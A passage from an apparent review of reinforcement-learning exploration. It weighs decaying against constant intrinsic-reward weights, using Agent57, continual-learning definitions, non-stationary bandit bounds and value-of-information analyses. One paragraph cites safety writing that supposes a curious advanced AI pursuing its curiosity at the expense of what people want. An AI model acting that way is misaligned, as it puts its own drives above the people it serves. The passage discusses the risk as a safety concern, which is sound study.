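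These results support one part of the argument for decay. The bonus, based on random network distillation, did not fade to zero within the training budget, and in one maze it grew. A policy trained on it to the end was often worse at the task. But leaving the bonus out of the task policy's training remedied this, and the exploring policy's weight never had to decay.

### Never Give Up and Agent57

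The best-known agents of this kind date from 2020. Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, objected to novelty bonuses that fade for good. Once a place is familiar, the agent has no incentive to return to it, even if it leads somewhere the agent has not yet explored. Their intrinsic reward is

iₜ = (novelty within the episode) × (lifetime novelty factor)

The agent measures novelty within an episode by comparing its observation with a memory that it empties at the start of each episode. The lifetime factor comes from random network distillation and is kept between 1 and 5. Since it never falls below 1, the agent is still rewarded in each new episode for visiting familiar places.

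A single policy trained on this reward would always be biased towards exploring. Never Give Up therefore trains 32 policies in one neural network, each with a constant weight β from 0 to 0.3. The policy with β = 0 learns the task, and the others explore to different degrees. In *Pong*, where scores range from −21 to 21, an agent with only one exploratory policy scored −9.4, while the β = 0 policy from the full family scored 19.6. Never Give Up was also the first agent to get a positive score in *Pitfall!* without human demonstrations or hand-crafted features.

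Sharing a network hurt performance in some games. In *Breakout*, the β = 0 policy scored 533, compared with 864 for the agent with a single exploratory policy. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the β = 0 policy was trained only on the task reward, yet it scored lower than the most exploratory policy because it had not learned the long sequences of moves that lead to the second level.

*Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) estimates extrinsic and intrinsic value with separate networks, so that large intrinsic rewards do not distort the agent's estimates for the task. The paper illustrates the problem with a room that contains one coin, where picking up the coin earns 1 and ends the episode. The best task policy goes straight to the coin, while a strongly exploratory policy avoids it and visits every other square. With a shared network, the task policy performed worse as the largest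 β (the weight on the intrinsic reward) rose, while separate networks made it much more robust to that increase.

The other change is in how the acting policy is chosen. Never Give Up chose among its policies at random. During training, Agent57 makes about half of its choices at random and otherwise favours the policies that have recently earned the most extrinsic reward. In several games it started with exploratory policies and moved to less exploratory ones, while in *Hero* it generally chose policies with a high β throughout. Each policy's weight stays constant, but how often the policy acts changes during training.

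Agent57 was the first agent to beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 Atari games in the usual test set, but it needed 78 billion frames. Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022) reached the same standard with 390 million frames in *Human-level Atari 200x faster*. Among other changes, they trained each policy on the experience of all the others. Sharing data had slightly reduced scores on hard exploration games in Never Give Up, and Kapturowski and colleagues needed several stabilising techniques to make sharing useful.

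*Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* trains several exploratory policies, each on its own intrinsic reward, and uses them to calculate how to improve a base policy for the extrinsic reward. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) explores with a tree search guided by uncertainty and trains no policy on an intrinsic reward during exploration, on the grounds that maximising intrinsic reward may be fundamentally inefficient for hard exploration problems.

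### One body and one stream of time

At the usual 60 frames per second, 78 billion frames is about 41 years of play, and 390 million is about 75 days. Never Give Up collected its experience from 256 copies of a game at once. Losing points while exploring in one copy has no effect outside the experiment. A robot has only one body, so the policy controlling it determines whether the parcels arrive.

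Suppose the exploring policy in the two-room example controls the agent 10 percent of the time and spends that time in room B. The agent earns 1 per step under the task policy and 0.8 under the exploring policy, for an average of 0.98. Even if the task policy has converged to the best policy, the agent's behavior has not, because the exploring policy still controls it part of the time.

In the staircase example, a robot that uses Q-learning finds that the short route beside the stairs is best for a robot that makes no random moves. If it takes that route while still making random moves on 5 percent of steps, it will sometimes fall. SARSA's estimates take the random moves into account, so the robot may learn a longer and safer route. In that case, the Q-learning robot makes fewer successful deliveries, even though Q-learning estimates the optimal policy better.

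*Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Xu et al., 2021) defines separate measures for two kinds of success. At every step, a learning algorithm produces an action and its current best guess at the optimal policy. Deployed evaluation tests the best guess, and continuing evaluation averages the reward from the actions over the agent's lifetime. For a cleaning robot, deployed evaluation measures how well it can clean a messy home, and continuing evaluation measures how clean the home stays while it learns.

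The two measures can rank the same methods differently. In one simulated task, a gripper had to move a mug to marked positions, with very few resets. One method used a novelty-seeking policy to move the gripper to new starting points between attempts. Its final task policy scored 0.96 out of 1, compared with 0.32 for ordinary reinforcement learning, but its average reward during training was 0.001 per step, compared with 0.012. When a legged robot had to walk to goals in a pen, the same method did better than ordinary reinforcement learning on both measures.

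*Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) studies a simpler setting, where a learner repeatedly chooses among options with random rewards. It proves a trade-off between minimizing cumulative regret, which is the total reward lost during learning, and minimizing simple regret, which is the expected loss from following the learner's final recommendation. The paper compares a trial of treatments for a severe disease, where every wrong choice harms a patient, with tests of a cosmetic cream, where only the product that goes on sale matters.

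If a strategy guarantees a cumulative regret of at most a constant times ε(n) after n choices, then for some ordering of the options its simple regret is at least

(Δ/2) exp(−D ε(n))

where Δ is the gap between the best and second-best options and D is a constant that depends on the problem. The best achievable cumulative regret grows like log n, so the simple regret of such a strategy falls no faster than a power of n. Trying all options equally often makes simple regret fall exponentially, but the cumulative regret then grows in proportion to n. For example, suppose the parcel robot has three routes that succeed 90, 80 and 50 percent of the time. If it takes them in rotation for 900 trips, it will almost certainly know the best one, but it will have lost about 150 deliveries. The theorem concerns long runs, and Bubeck and colleagues show that strategies with low cumulative regret can also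 give better recommendations when n is small or moderate.

Exploration causes a robot other problems besides missed deliveries. The robot in *The Open Ant* (2026) gradually wore holes in its feet while it learned. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, lists slow interaction, costly resets, wear and safety risks among the reasons large-scale random exploration is generally impractical in the physical world. *Practice Is Not Free* (2026) proposes rewarding a robot's practice schedule for the skill gained, minus a penalty for the time, joint movement and human help it uses, but has not yet tested schedules that include these penalties.

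Good engineering can reduce the risk of mechanical failure. In *Physical Atari*, Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026) built a robot that learns to play Atari games with a real joystick, and it ran for weeks without breaking down. They also found that even small differences between conditions during learning and later use could greatly reduce performance. It is therefore also risky to let a robot explore first and then freeze its task policy.

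If lifetime reward matters and the environment never changes, the exploring policy's share of control has to shrink, even though its β can stay constant. Exploration never has to end, though. If the exploring policy controls the nth episode with probability 1/n, it controls about 7 of the first 1,000 episodes and 14 of the first million. The expected number grows without limit, while the average reward lost to exploring per episode goes to zero. The robot also keeps its exploring policy, so it can use that policy more often later without raising β and retraining.

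This arrangement suits an exploration bonus better than a drive. A reward for keeping 30 percent of the battery in reserve has no effect on a task policy that trains without it. Whenever that policy is in control, the robot will let its charge fall below the reserve if doing so helps with deliveries.

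## Learning when there is no fixed optimum

Lowering β to zero makes sense if training ends and the task then stays the same, because the agent can explore first and use what it has learned afterwards. Baldassarre describes a robotics competition in which a simulated robot with a camera, an arm and a gripper first plays with objects without any goal or reward, and then has to recreate arrangements of those objects. He compares the two phases to childhood and adulthood, but notes that robots often have to explore and do useful work at the same time.

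The task may also change. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues (2022), lists what can change over time: the effects of actions, the rewards, what the agent observes and which actions it can take. It also describes a second view, in which the world's rules never change but the agent cannot see everything that matters. For example, a caretaker may lock a door on some days, following a fixed timetable that the parcel robot can't see. A robot that takes the same route every day will often do worse than one that tries the door.

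### Tracking and converging

A learner converges if its estimates settle on fixed values, and tracks if it keeps adjusting them to recent experience. *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* (Sutton, Koop and Silver, 2007) showed that tracking can beat any converging algorithm even when the environment never changes.

*Investigating Experience* (Koop, 2008) describes the experiments in detail. In the simpler one, an agent wanders at random among 20 positions, 10 in a black region and 10 in a white region. At each step it either moves or looks at the colour, and it must predict the probability of seeing black. Its memory holds a single adjustable number, so it cannot learn the colour of each position. The best fixed prediction is 0.5, which gives an average error of −ln 0.5, or 0.69.

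A tracking agent moves its prediction towards the colour it has just seen. This helps because an agent that has just seen black is probably still in the black region. With a well-chosen step size, the average error was 0.10 when the agent looked on 80 percent of steps, 0.24 at 50 percent and 0.45 at 20 percent. With very large step sizes, tracking did worse than the fixed prediction.

The other experiment used Go on a 5-by-5 board. One agent learned a single way of evaluating positions over many games, while the other learned a new one during each game from simulated play. The second agent won most of the games, although it had less learning time overall.

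These experiments changed the step size, not β, and in the colour task the agent looked equally often throughout. But the benefit of tracking was smaller when the agent looked less often. An agent that stops exploring can therefore miss a change even with a constant learning rate, because it has no new observations to learn from.

### Continual reinforcement learning

Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, define a continual problem as one in which the best agents never stop learning. They choose a set of behaviours, called a basis, and describe a learning agent as one that switches between them. An agent stops learning if it "eventually adopts one of these fixed base behaviours permanently" (*Ergodic Risk Measures*, 2025).

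In the two-room example, let the basis be "always choose room A" and "always choose room B", and let long-run average reward measure an agent's performance. If room B permanently becomes the better room, an agent can switch to it, settle there and be among the best, so the problem is not continual by this definition even though the environment changed. If the better room keeps changing indefinitely at random times, every agent that settles in one room loses reward, so the problem is continual.

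Abel and colleagues tested a similar case. Their environment switched among ten versions of a grid world with different walls and rewards. A switch occurred with probability 0.001 at each step, with no signal to the agent. Over 250 runs, Q-learning with a constant step size of 0.1 earned more reward on average than Q-learning whose step size decayed to zero. Both agents chose random actions 15 percent of the time throughout, so the experiment measured the effect of ending learning rather than exploration.

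Whether a problem is continual also depends on the basis. If the basis includes the rule "check the other room every hundred steps and stay in the better one", an agent that always follows this rule has stopped learning by the definition, although it still responds to every change. Abel and colleagues accept this dependence and argue that computing limits and the agent's design usually narrow the choice of basis. Even so, the definition alone is not enough to decide whether β should stay above zero.

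### Open-endedness

Open-ended learning also requires that new things keep appearing. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define this for any system that produces a sequence of artifacts, such as a robot's successive policies. An observer studies the artifacts up to time t and predicts the one at a later time T. Let ℓ(t, T) be the error of that prediction. The system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions:

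- Novelty: for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnability: E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)] whenever t < t′ < T.

Novelty means that there will always be later artifacts that are harder to predict, and learnability means that studying more of the past always helps the observer predict them. The noisy television fails the novelty condition because the observer gradually learns how often each kind of image appears, after which no future image is harder to predict than the others. If someone keeps switching to unrelated random channels, the images are novel again but not learnable, because the old channels hold no information about the next one.

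Hughes and colleagues also apply the definition to AdA, an agent that trains on tasks selected from 25 billion variants in a simulated three-dimensional world. A human observer sees it gain new abilities for about a month before the novelty starts to plateau. Hughes and colleagues attribute the plateau to the limited richness of the tasks and the size of the agent's neural network. A lasting intrinsic reward would not remove either limit. A robot without such a reward might still keep learning if people kept giving it new tasks.

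Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agent-centric learning* that intrinsic rewards such as curiosity and empowerment tie an agent's learning to its current environment. In a world like *Minecraft*, an agent that seeks control over its surroundings might build a wooden fortress suited to a forest, which would be of little use if the agent moved to a desert. They propose rewarding the agent for keeping its knowledge easy to adapt, and illustrate the idea with an agent that learns to play melodies. A constant β may therefore keep an agent exploring without preparing it for a very different task.

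### Bandits with changing rewards

The clearest theory about exploration in a changing world concerns bandit problems, studied by Bubeck and colleagues, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with random rewards. A standard method, the upper confidence bound (UCB), adds a fading bonus to each option's estimated reward and picks the option with the highest total. If the reward distributions never change, its regret (the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best option) grows only as log T over T steps.

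UCB achieves this by rarely trying the options that look worse. Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, prove that this makes it vulnerable to change. They compare a learner's regret R when nothing changes with its regret R* when a poor option becomes the best one for an unknown period. Outside some extreme cases,

R* ≥ C T / R

where C depends on the rewards. A method whose regret is of order log T in a stable world therefore has a regret of at least order T/log T in some changing ones. Ignoring constants, a million steps give a regret of about 14 without changes and 72,000 with them. No method can keep both below order √T, which is 1,000 here.

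Garivier and Moulines also analyse a version of UCB that uses only the last τ steps. Old observations drop out of this window, so the bonus for a neglected option grows back and the learner eventually tries it again. The expected number of times it chooses a particular option when that option is not the best is at most

C(τ) T (log τ)/τ + τΥ + (log τ)²

where Υ is the number of changes. The first term is the cost of relearning what has dropped out of the window, and the second is the cost of using outdated observations after each change. A window of order √(T log T / Υ) balances them and gives a bound of order √(ΥT log T). With four changes in a million steps, that is about 7,400 wrong choices, again ignoring constants.

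The result holds under these conditions:

- The rewards are independent and lie within a known range.
- They change abruptly and keep the same distribution between changes.
- The designer knows T and Υ when choosing the window.

C(τ) also increases as the gap between the best option and the others shrinks. Mendelson and Tadmor (2025), in *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia*, prove that if this gap can be arbitrarily small, the worst-case regret is at least of order T^(2/3) for every window length, even with at most one change.

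If nothing changes, the best window is the whole history, which gives ordinary UCB. If changes continue at a steady rate, the window has to stay short and the bound grows in proportion to T, so it no longer guarantees that the average loss per step will fall to zero.

Garivier and Moulines simulated three options over 10,000 steps. The first succeeded 50 percent of the time and the second 30 percent. The third succeeded 40 percent of the time, except between steps 3,000 and 5,000, when it succeeded 90 percent of the time. Ordinary UCB detected the improvement quickly because it had tried the third option so rarely that the option's bonus was still large. After the third option got worse again, UCB took a very long time to return to the first. The windowed version concentrated on the best option much sooner after changes.

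### When checking the other room pays

In the two-room example, suppose the agent can change rooms at any step, and room B's task reward later rises from 0.8 to 1.5 per step while room A's stays at 1. An agent whose weight has reached zero, and which has no other reason to explore, never returns to room B, so from then on it earns 0.5 less per step than it could.

Another agent visits room B on one step in a hundred, chosen at random. Before the change, each visit loses it 0.2 in reward, an average of 0.002 per step. After the change, the agent takes about 100 steps to discover the higher reward and loses about 50 in reward during that time.

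If the change comes after S steps and the agent then runs for L more, it loses about 0.002S + 50 by checking and 0.5L by never checking. Checking is better if L is more than about 100 + 0.004S. For example, if the change comes after 100,000 steps, the agent needs only 500 more steps to make up for what it lost by checking.

The designer usually doesn't know whether a change will come. Suppose the agent has 10,000 steps left, and room B improves at a random time during them with probability q. An agent that never checks room B loses 2,500q in reward on average, because a change would come halfway through on average. An agent that checks one step in a hundred loses about 20 if nothing changes and 60 if something does. Checking this often is better than never checking if q is above about 0.8 percent. If the agent checks only once in a thousand steps, the threshold drops to about 0.1 percent.

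Decay to zero is better if change is less likely than that, or if the agent has too little time left to benefit. It can also be better if each check carries a large penalty. If the penalty were 20 instead of 0.2, perhaps because the robot risked a fall, checking one step in a hundred would be worthwhile only if q were above about 58 percent.

The best frequency depends on how often the world changes. Suppose changes with the same costs come every M steps on average. If the agent checks with probability p at each step, its average loss per step is about

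0.2p + 0.5/(pM)

The loss per step is lowest when p = √(2.5/M). If a change comes about every 25,000 steps, the agent should check one step in a hundred, and the loss is 0.004 per step. If changes come every 2.5 million steps, it should check one step in a thousand, and the loss falls to 0.0004. Over T steps with N changes, the lowest total loss is about 0.63√(NT), which grows with N and T in the same way as the bandit bound, apart from the bound's logarithm.

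These figures apply to an agent that needs only one observation to detect the change. An agent that averages all its past observations responds much more slowly. After 10,000 steps it has seen about 100 rewards of 0.8 in room B, and it needs 41 rewards of 1.5 before the average exceeds 1. At one check per hundred steps, that takes about 4,100 steps, and the agent loses about 2,000 in reward instead of 50.

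Mendelson and Tadmor call this effect "belief inertia". They prove that an agent that averages its whole history and explores at random at any constant rate can lose at least T/8 with one change. An agent that explores first and then commits to one of K options can lose at least (1 − 1/K)T, which is half the maximum reward when there are two options. Continued exploration is therefore not enough unless the agent also discounts or discards old evidence.

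### A constant β is not enough

A constant β does not guarantee that the agent will keep checking. With the fading bonus of 0.5/√n and β = 1, the agent left room B for good after six steps. The room's visit count never falls, so the bonus never grows back. The agent would therefore miss the improvement, as would one whose β had decayed to zero.

The bonus can bring the agent back only if it recovers while the agent is away. Suppose the intrinsic reward for entering room B is 0.002 times the number of steps since the last visit. With β = 1, an agent that compares the two rooms one step at a time returns after about 100 steps, when the weighted bonus exceeds the 0.2 that the agent gives up by switching rooms. With β = 0.1, it returns after about 1,000 steps. β now controls how often the agent checks room B, so a lower β suits a more stable world. If β = 0, the agent never checks.

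This kind of reward does not fade for good, so a constant β permanently reduces extrinsic return in a world that never changes. With one check per hundred steps, the loss is 0.002 per step, as before. In a changing world, the same checks can increase extrinsic return over the agent's lifetime. The argument for decay is based on comparing policies for a single fixed task, where the checks only reduce return.

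### Learning a sequence of rewards

The same trade-off appeared when Meier and Mujika, in *Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning with Neural Reward Functions*, trained agents on a sequence of rewards. Each time the agent learned to reach the rewarded places in a maze, their algorithm lowered the reward there and raised it just beyond. The maze was 32 by 32 squares, with a danger zone where a wrong move sent the agent back to the start. An agent moving at random would need about 7 × 10²⁷ attempts on average to reach the far corner.

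Meier and Mujika observed that a policy can become almost deterministic by the end of learning, which slows or stops it from learning a new reward. They therefore kept most of the trained policy network but set its final layer to zero, so the agent again chose every action equally often. They also reused the network that estimates future reward and started each attempt with some steps from the previous policy.

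With all three methods, the agent learned every reward in a sequence of about 40. Agents that lacked one of the methods got stuck after an average of 19 to 29 rewards, over three runs each. The experiment tested how well knowledge transfers from one reward to the next, so it does not show how much renewed exploration helped.

In a separate test that bears more directly on the weight, the agents received an extra reward for varying their actions, with a coefficient that plays the same role as β. Raising this coefficient helped the agents cover more of the maze, up to a point. Beyond that, they failed to learn to reach distant rewards because, as Meier and Mujika note, the extra reward changes which policy is optimal. The best results came from an adaptive coefficient, set to 0.0025 in most places and 0.035 where the agent was earning reward. Agents using it visited every part of the maze in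 every run.

Meier and Mujika's algorithm created each new reward itself, so it could always reset the policy at the right time. A robot in a building usually gets no signal that a reset is due.

### Resetting the weight when something changes

A defender of decay can reply that β can decay to zero while the world is stable and go back up after a change. *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022) suggests something similar for learning speed, which an agent could reduce for parts of its environment that appear stable and increase when they start to change.

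This works if the change affects what the agent is already doing. Suppose the agent has stopped exploring and stays in room A. If room A's reward drops to 0.5, the agent notices at once and can start exploring again. If room B improves instead, the agent doesn't detect it, because it never visits room B and its experience in room A is unchanged.

Research on bandits confirms this distinction. *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits* (2019) explains that methods that detect changes usually force the learner to try every option regularly, because UCB alone tries poor options too rarely to detect an improvement. It mentions two special cases in which researchers have dropped this requirement. In one, all options change at the same time, so any of them can reveal the change. In the other, rewards never increase.

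*Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs* (Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues, 2025) combines an ordinary bandit method with a separate change detector. If there are A options and the forced exploration rate is α, the learner tries every option once in each block of A/α steps. When the detector finds a change in any option, the learner discards all its observations and starts again. With two rooms and α = 0.02, each block lasts 100 steps and includes one forced visit to room B, the same checking rate as in the example above. Huang and colleagues prove that the regret of such methods is close to the best possible if the changes are far enough apart to detect.

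A change detector also has to respond within the agent's lifetime. Huang and colleagues cite an analysis of MASTER, a well-known method for learning in changing environments, which found that its change test never triggers in runs shorter than 143 billion steps, or about 4,500 years at one step per second.

#### Checking less often over time

Checking at a constant rate takes up a constant share of the agent's steps, and the designer has to know how many changes to expect to choose the rate well. In *Diminishing Exploration*, Li, Hsieh and Huang (2024) avoid this by checking less and less often after the last detected change and restarting the schedule when the detector finds another. In the simplest setting for two options, checks begin 1, 4, 9, 16, ... steps after the last detection, so there are about √t checks in t steps.

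After a million steps without a change, this agent has checked room B about 1,000 times and lost a total of 200. An agent that checks one step in a hundred has lost 2,000. If room B then improves, the first agent takes about 1,000 steps on average to check it and loses another 500, while the second loses another 50. The first agent's total loss is therefore 700, compared with 2,050 for the second.

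Li and colleagues prove that, with a suitable detector, the regret is of order √(MKT), up to logarithmic factors, where K is the number of options and M is the number of periods between changes. The designer doesn't need to know M. In their simulations, this method generally lost less reward than checking at a constant rate. *A Modularized Framework for Piecewise-Stationary Restless Bandits* (2026) extends the approach to restless bandits, in which an option's condition can change even when the learner doesn't choose it.

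This is a form of decay, but it never reaches zero. A decay rate slow enough for convergence in a fixed world can still be far too fast for a changing one. Suppose an agent instead checks room B with probability 1/n at step n. That satisfies the GLIE requirement to keep trying every action forever. But after a million steps, the agent has only an even chance of checking again within the next million, and could easily lose 500,000 after a change.

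#### Resetting by the clock

The designer can also restart exploration at regular intervals without trying to detect changes. *Forced Exploration in Bandit Problems* (2023) does this and uses a sliding window to drop old observations. The method's regret is of order √(TB), up to logarithmic factors, where B is the number of changes and does not grow with T.

With the fading bonus in the two-room example, resetting the visit count every 10,000 steps sends the agent back to room B for six steps. The agent loses 1.2 in reward per reset, or 0.00012 per step. If room B improves at a random time, the agent finds out after 5,000 steps on average and loses about 2,500 in reward. More frequent resets would shorten this delay but lose more reward while nothing changes.

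#### From two rooms to a building

Checking every option takes longer as the number of options grows. If the parcel robot had to watch 1,000 rooms and spent one step in a hundred on checks, it would see each room once every 100,000 steps, even ignoring travel time. Huang and colleagues prove that for any method there is a changing bandit problem on which the regret is at least of order √(ANT), where A is the number of options and N is the number of changes. Multiplying the number of options by 100 therefore multiplies the unavoidable worst-case regret by about 10.

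Bandit theory also assumes that the learner has a complete list of its options. A new wing adds places that were not on the robot's list, so regular checks of the old rooms might never reveal it. If the building's manager told the robot about the wing, the designer could raise β without any detector. Otherwise, the robot has to go somewhere it has no record of to find the wing, and a bonus based on the time since its last visit to each known room would not send it there.

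## Whether an agent without intrinsic reward would still explore

An agent whose β has reached zero may still have a reason to explore, because what it learns could raise its extrinsic return. The parcel robot might look for a new wing in case it contains a shortcut. If the task reward is enough to motivate all useful exploration, the designer can let an exploration bonus decay without losing anything. The task reward can motivate such exploration only in an agent that can plan around what it might learn, looks far enough ahead to benefit, and allows for the possibility that its world will change.

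### The value of information

*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) describes a caterpillar that hatches on a weed, where each step of eating gives a reward of 21. A nearby bush gives 150 per step with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise. Moving between the plants gives a reward of −5, and the caterpillar has to eat at the bush to find out what it offers. The discount factor γ is 0.95.

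Eating at the weed for ever is worth 21/(1 − 0.95) = 420. Moving to the bush and staying there regardless is worth only 280 on average. But the caterpillar can also try the bush and then decide where to stay. If the bush is good, eating there for ever is worth 3,000. If it is empty, one wasted step, the journey back and a life on the weed are together worth 374. Trying the bush is therefore worth

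−5 + 0.95 × (0.1 × 3,000 + 0.9 × 374) ≈ 600

This is more than 420, although the calculation includes no intrinsic reward. The caterpillar gains because it can change its plan after it learns what the bush offers.

The caterpillar faces a Bayes-adaptive decision problem. In such a problem, the state includes the agent's whole history of observations, h, as well as its physical situation, s. The agent starts with a prior over the environments it might be in and updates it after each observation. An action can then be worthwhile because it leads to a state in which the agent knows more. Lidayan and colleagues define the value of the information in h as

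V*(s, h) − V*(s, h₀)

where V* is the highest expected extrinsic return from a state and h₀ is what the agent knew at the start. A noisy television supplies endless information in the statistical sense, but its value by this definition is zero if the images don't help with the task.

The optimal policy for a Bayes-adaptive problem explores only when exploring raises the expected return, so sometimes it doesn't explore at all. With γ = 0.8, staying on the weed has an expected return of 105 and trying the bush about 100.5, so the caterpillar should stay. One caterpillar in ten then never discovers that the plant beside it is much better. As Lidayan and colleagues point out, an optimal learner does not always explore enough to find the best policy for its environment. The GLIE condition, by contrast, requires an agent to try everything infinitely often, whether or not doing so raises the expected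 return.

### Intrinsic rewards as estimates of this value

Exact planning of this kind is feasible only for tiny problems because the number of histories grows so fast. With two actions and two possible outcomes for each, there are more than a million histories after ten steps. Common methods such as Q-learning and policy gradients avoid this by treating the agent's current beliefs as final. A caterpillar that reasons this way compares 420 with 280 and stays on the weed, even if its prior is correct.

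According to Lidayan and colleagues, many intrinsic rewards compensate for this error by giving the agent extra reward for information it would otherwise undervalue. How well this works depends on the environment. Prediction error works well where surprising events teach the agent something useful, and visit counts do where unfamiliar places are worth knowing about. Information gain rewards the agent for learning anything about its environment, whether or not it is useful, so it can distract an agent in a world full of irrelevant detail.

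In one experiment, an agent had 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward. A shaping reward based on the number of different levers tried led the agent to try more of them. That number cannot exceed 100, so the shaping reward settled to a constant, and the agent converged on the rewarding lever. Another agent earned a bonus for varying its recent pulls. It kept leaving the rewarding lever to collect the bonus, long after it had learned all it could from the others.

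On this account, designers have to consider decaying β partly because real intrinsic rewards only roughly match the value of information. A reward that matched it exactly would shrink on its own when nothing useful remained to be learned, and grow again when old knowledge became unreliable.

### Planning for a change

A good planner goes back to check on old options only if it believes they may have changed. In the two-room example, suppose the agent thinks that room B may have risen permanently from 0.8 to 1.5 per step since its last visit, and let p be the probability that it has. With γ = 0.9, staying in room A is worth 10. Visiting room B for one step and then settling in the better room is worth

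15p + (1 − p)(0.8 + 0.9 × 10) = 9.8 + 5.2p

The visit is worthwhile once p exceeds about 3.8 percent. If the agent believes the rise has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening at each step, p reaches this level about 400 steps after the last visit. If it believes the chance is 1 in a million, it waits about 40,000 steps. An agent that is certain room B never changes does not go back, however well it plans.

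So the agent can check room B at sensible intervals with β at zero, but only if its designer supplies a reasonable belief about how often rooms change or the agent learns one. Its prior must also allow for places it doesn't know about, such as the parcel robot's new wing.

### Curiosity as a means to an end

Steven Byrnes's *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety: The technical alignment problem* discusses the same issue for hypothetical future AI that is much more capable and learns in a way similar to the brain. It includes curiosity among the rewards that designers may build in even though they do not ultimately want the behaviour it rewards. It warns that a curiosity drive makes safety problems worse, because an AI that values satisfying its curiosity may do so at the expense of what people want from it. That is a reason to turn the drive down as soon as the system can manage without it.

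An agent without intrinsic reward probably can't explore deliberately at the start of training, because it knows too little about the world and its own abilities to judge whether an investigation would be useful. After long experience, it may have learned that looking into surprises tends to help with whatever it is trying to do. It can then seek information as a means to an end, as people do when they read a dull manual to repair a boiler. *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* makes a similar distinction. To achieve difficult things, an AI probably has to notice what confuses it and investigate until it has an explanation, but it doesn't have to value this for its own sake.

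This argument is plausible, but it is about systems that nobody has built, and it doesn't establish when designers could safely remove the intrinsic reward. One objection is that circumstances change, and a system without curiosity might fail to keep up. The usual reply, that a sufficiently intelligent system would notice it was exploring too little and correct this, holds only when the system can see the failure, and an agent that stays in room A can't see that room B has improved.

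Whether an agent develops a habit of seeking information also depends on what it experienced in training. If the parcel robot spent months in a building where nothing changed, it would have learned that looking around wastes time. Removing its exploration bonus then would leave it poorly prepared to explore a wing added later.

### Agents with limited planning or memory

The argument that an agent would still explore because information is valuable assumes a capable agent. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018) notes that all practical agents are limited in computation, in how they represent the world or in how much data they can collect. For such agents, the reward that defines success is not always the best one to train on.

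Singh, Lewis and Barto, in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this idea into the optimal reward framework. The designer fixes an agent, a range of environments and a measure of success F, such as the total extrinsic reward over the agent's life. The optimal reward r* is the one that leads to the most success when this particular agent learns from it:

r* = argmaxᵣ E[ F(the agent's life when it learns from r) ]

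The task reward is one of the candidates, so the agent does at least as well on average with r* as with the task reward. It may do better if another reward makes up for one of the agent's weaknesses.

*Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* describes a simulated bird that lives for 10,000 steps on a 3-by-3 grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, and the bird can see it only from the same square. When the bird eats the worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird learns a model of its world and plans with it at every step. But the model uses only the bird's current observation as its state, so it cannot represent which corridors the bird has just found empty.

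The intrinsic reward was 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. It is 0.5 after two steps and 0.9 after ten, so it recovers while the bird is elsewhere. The best weights in a search were 0.989 on this reward and 0.147 on eating, which corresponds to a β of about 6.7.

Birds with this constant weight ate 409 worms on average, and birds that moved at random ate 61. Birds with only the task reward ate about one worm. Their model led them to expect food where they had found it before, and they got stuck. Lowering β to zero late in life would leave a bird with the same faulty model and no incentive to check the other corridors.

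This result contradicts the second premise of the argument for decay, that training brings the agent to the best policy for whatever reward it trains on. The bird plans perfectly well, but its model cannot represent the problem, so the right objective is not enough to make it behave correctly. However, the example is designed to favour lasting exploration, since the worm keeps moving and the bird has to search for as long as it lives.

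#### What happens as the limits disappear

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, ran the same task for 200,000 steps and added a bird that remembered which corridors it had checked since its last meal. With only the task reward, this bird ate 0.115 worms per step. The bird without this memory ate 0.075 with the best intrinsic reward and almost none without it. The intrinsic reward therefore partly substituted for memory, and the bird with better memory didn't need it.

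In another version, the bird could always see the worm but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. It never needed to look more than eight steps ahead to reach food, so at a planning depth of eight or more, the task reward alone was optimal. At a depth of zero, the bird moved at random whatever its reward. At depths in between, the intrinsic reward helped a great deal, in some cases at least as much as planning two steps further.

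Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would gain nothing from a separate reward, and that the possible gain shrinks as agents improve. This agrees with the argument from the value of information. But what counts as a limit depends on the task, since planning eight steps ahead is enough on a 3-by-3 grid but eight steps are far too few in an office building.

#### A short life with a late reward

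A limited lifetime can have the same effect as limited planning. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* also describes agents that lived for 20,000 steps in a grid with two boxes, where food appeared only in the second half of their lives. To eat, an agent had to open a closed box and take the food on the next step. The best of 54,000 candidate rewards gave hungry agents a higher reward when they opened a box than when they did not, so they practised finding and opening boxes before there was food inside. These agents ate more over their lives than agents with the best reward based on eating alone.

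The paper uses this case to criticise shaping rewards that leave the best policy unchanged. The effect of such a reward disappears as the agent learns, so the agent could have stopped opening boxes by the time food arrives. However, some rewards led agents to keep both boxes open even more of the time, and those agents neglected to eat.

### Rewards learned over whole lifetimes

Testing thousands of rewards one by one is impractical for larger problems. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, instead trained a neural network to produce the intrinsic reward. The network takes as input the agent's entire history across the many episodes of its lifetime. The agent starts each lifetime with a random policy and learns only from the network's output. Over many lifetimes, a second learning process adjusts the network so that agents earn more extrinsic reward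 per lifetime. Researchers don't have to choose a separate weight, because the network can change the size of its reward at any time.

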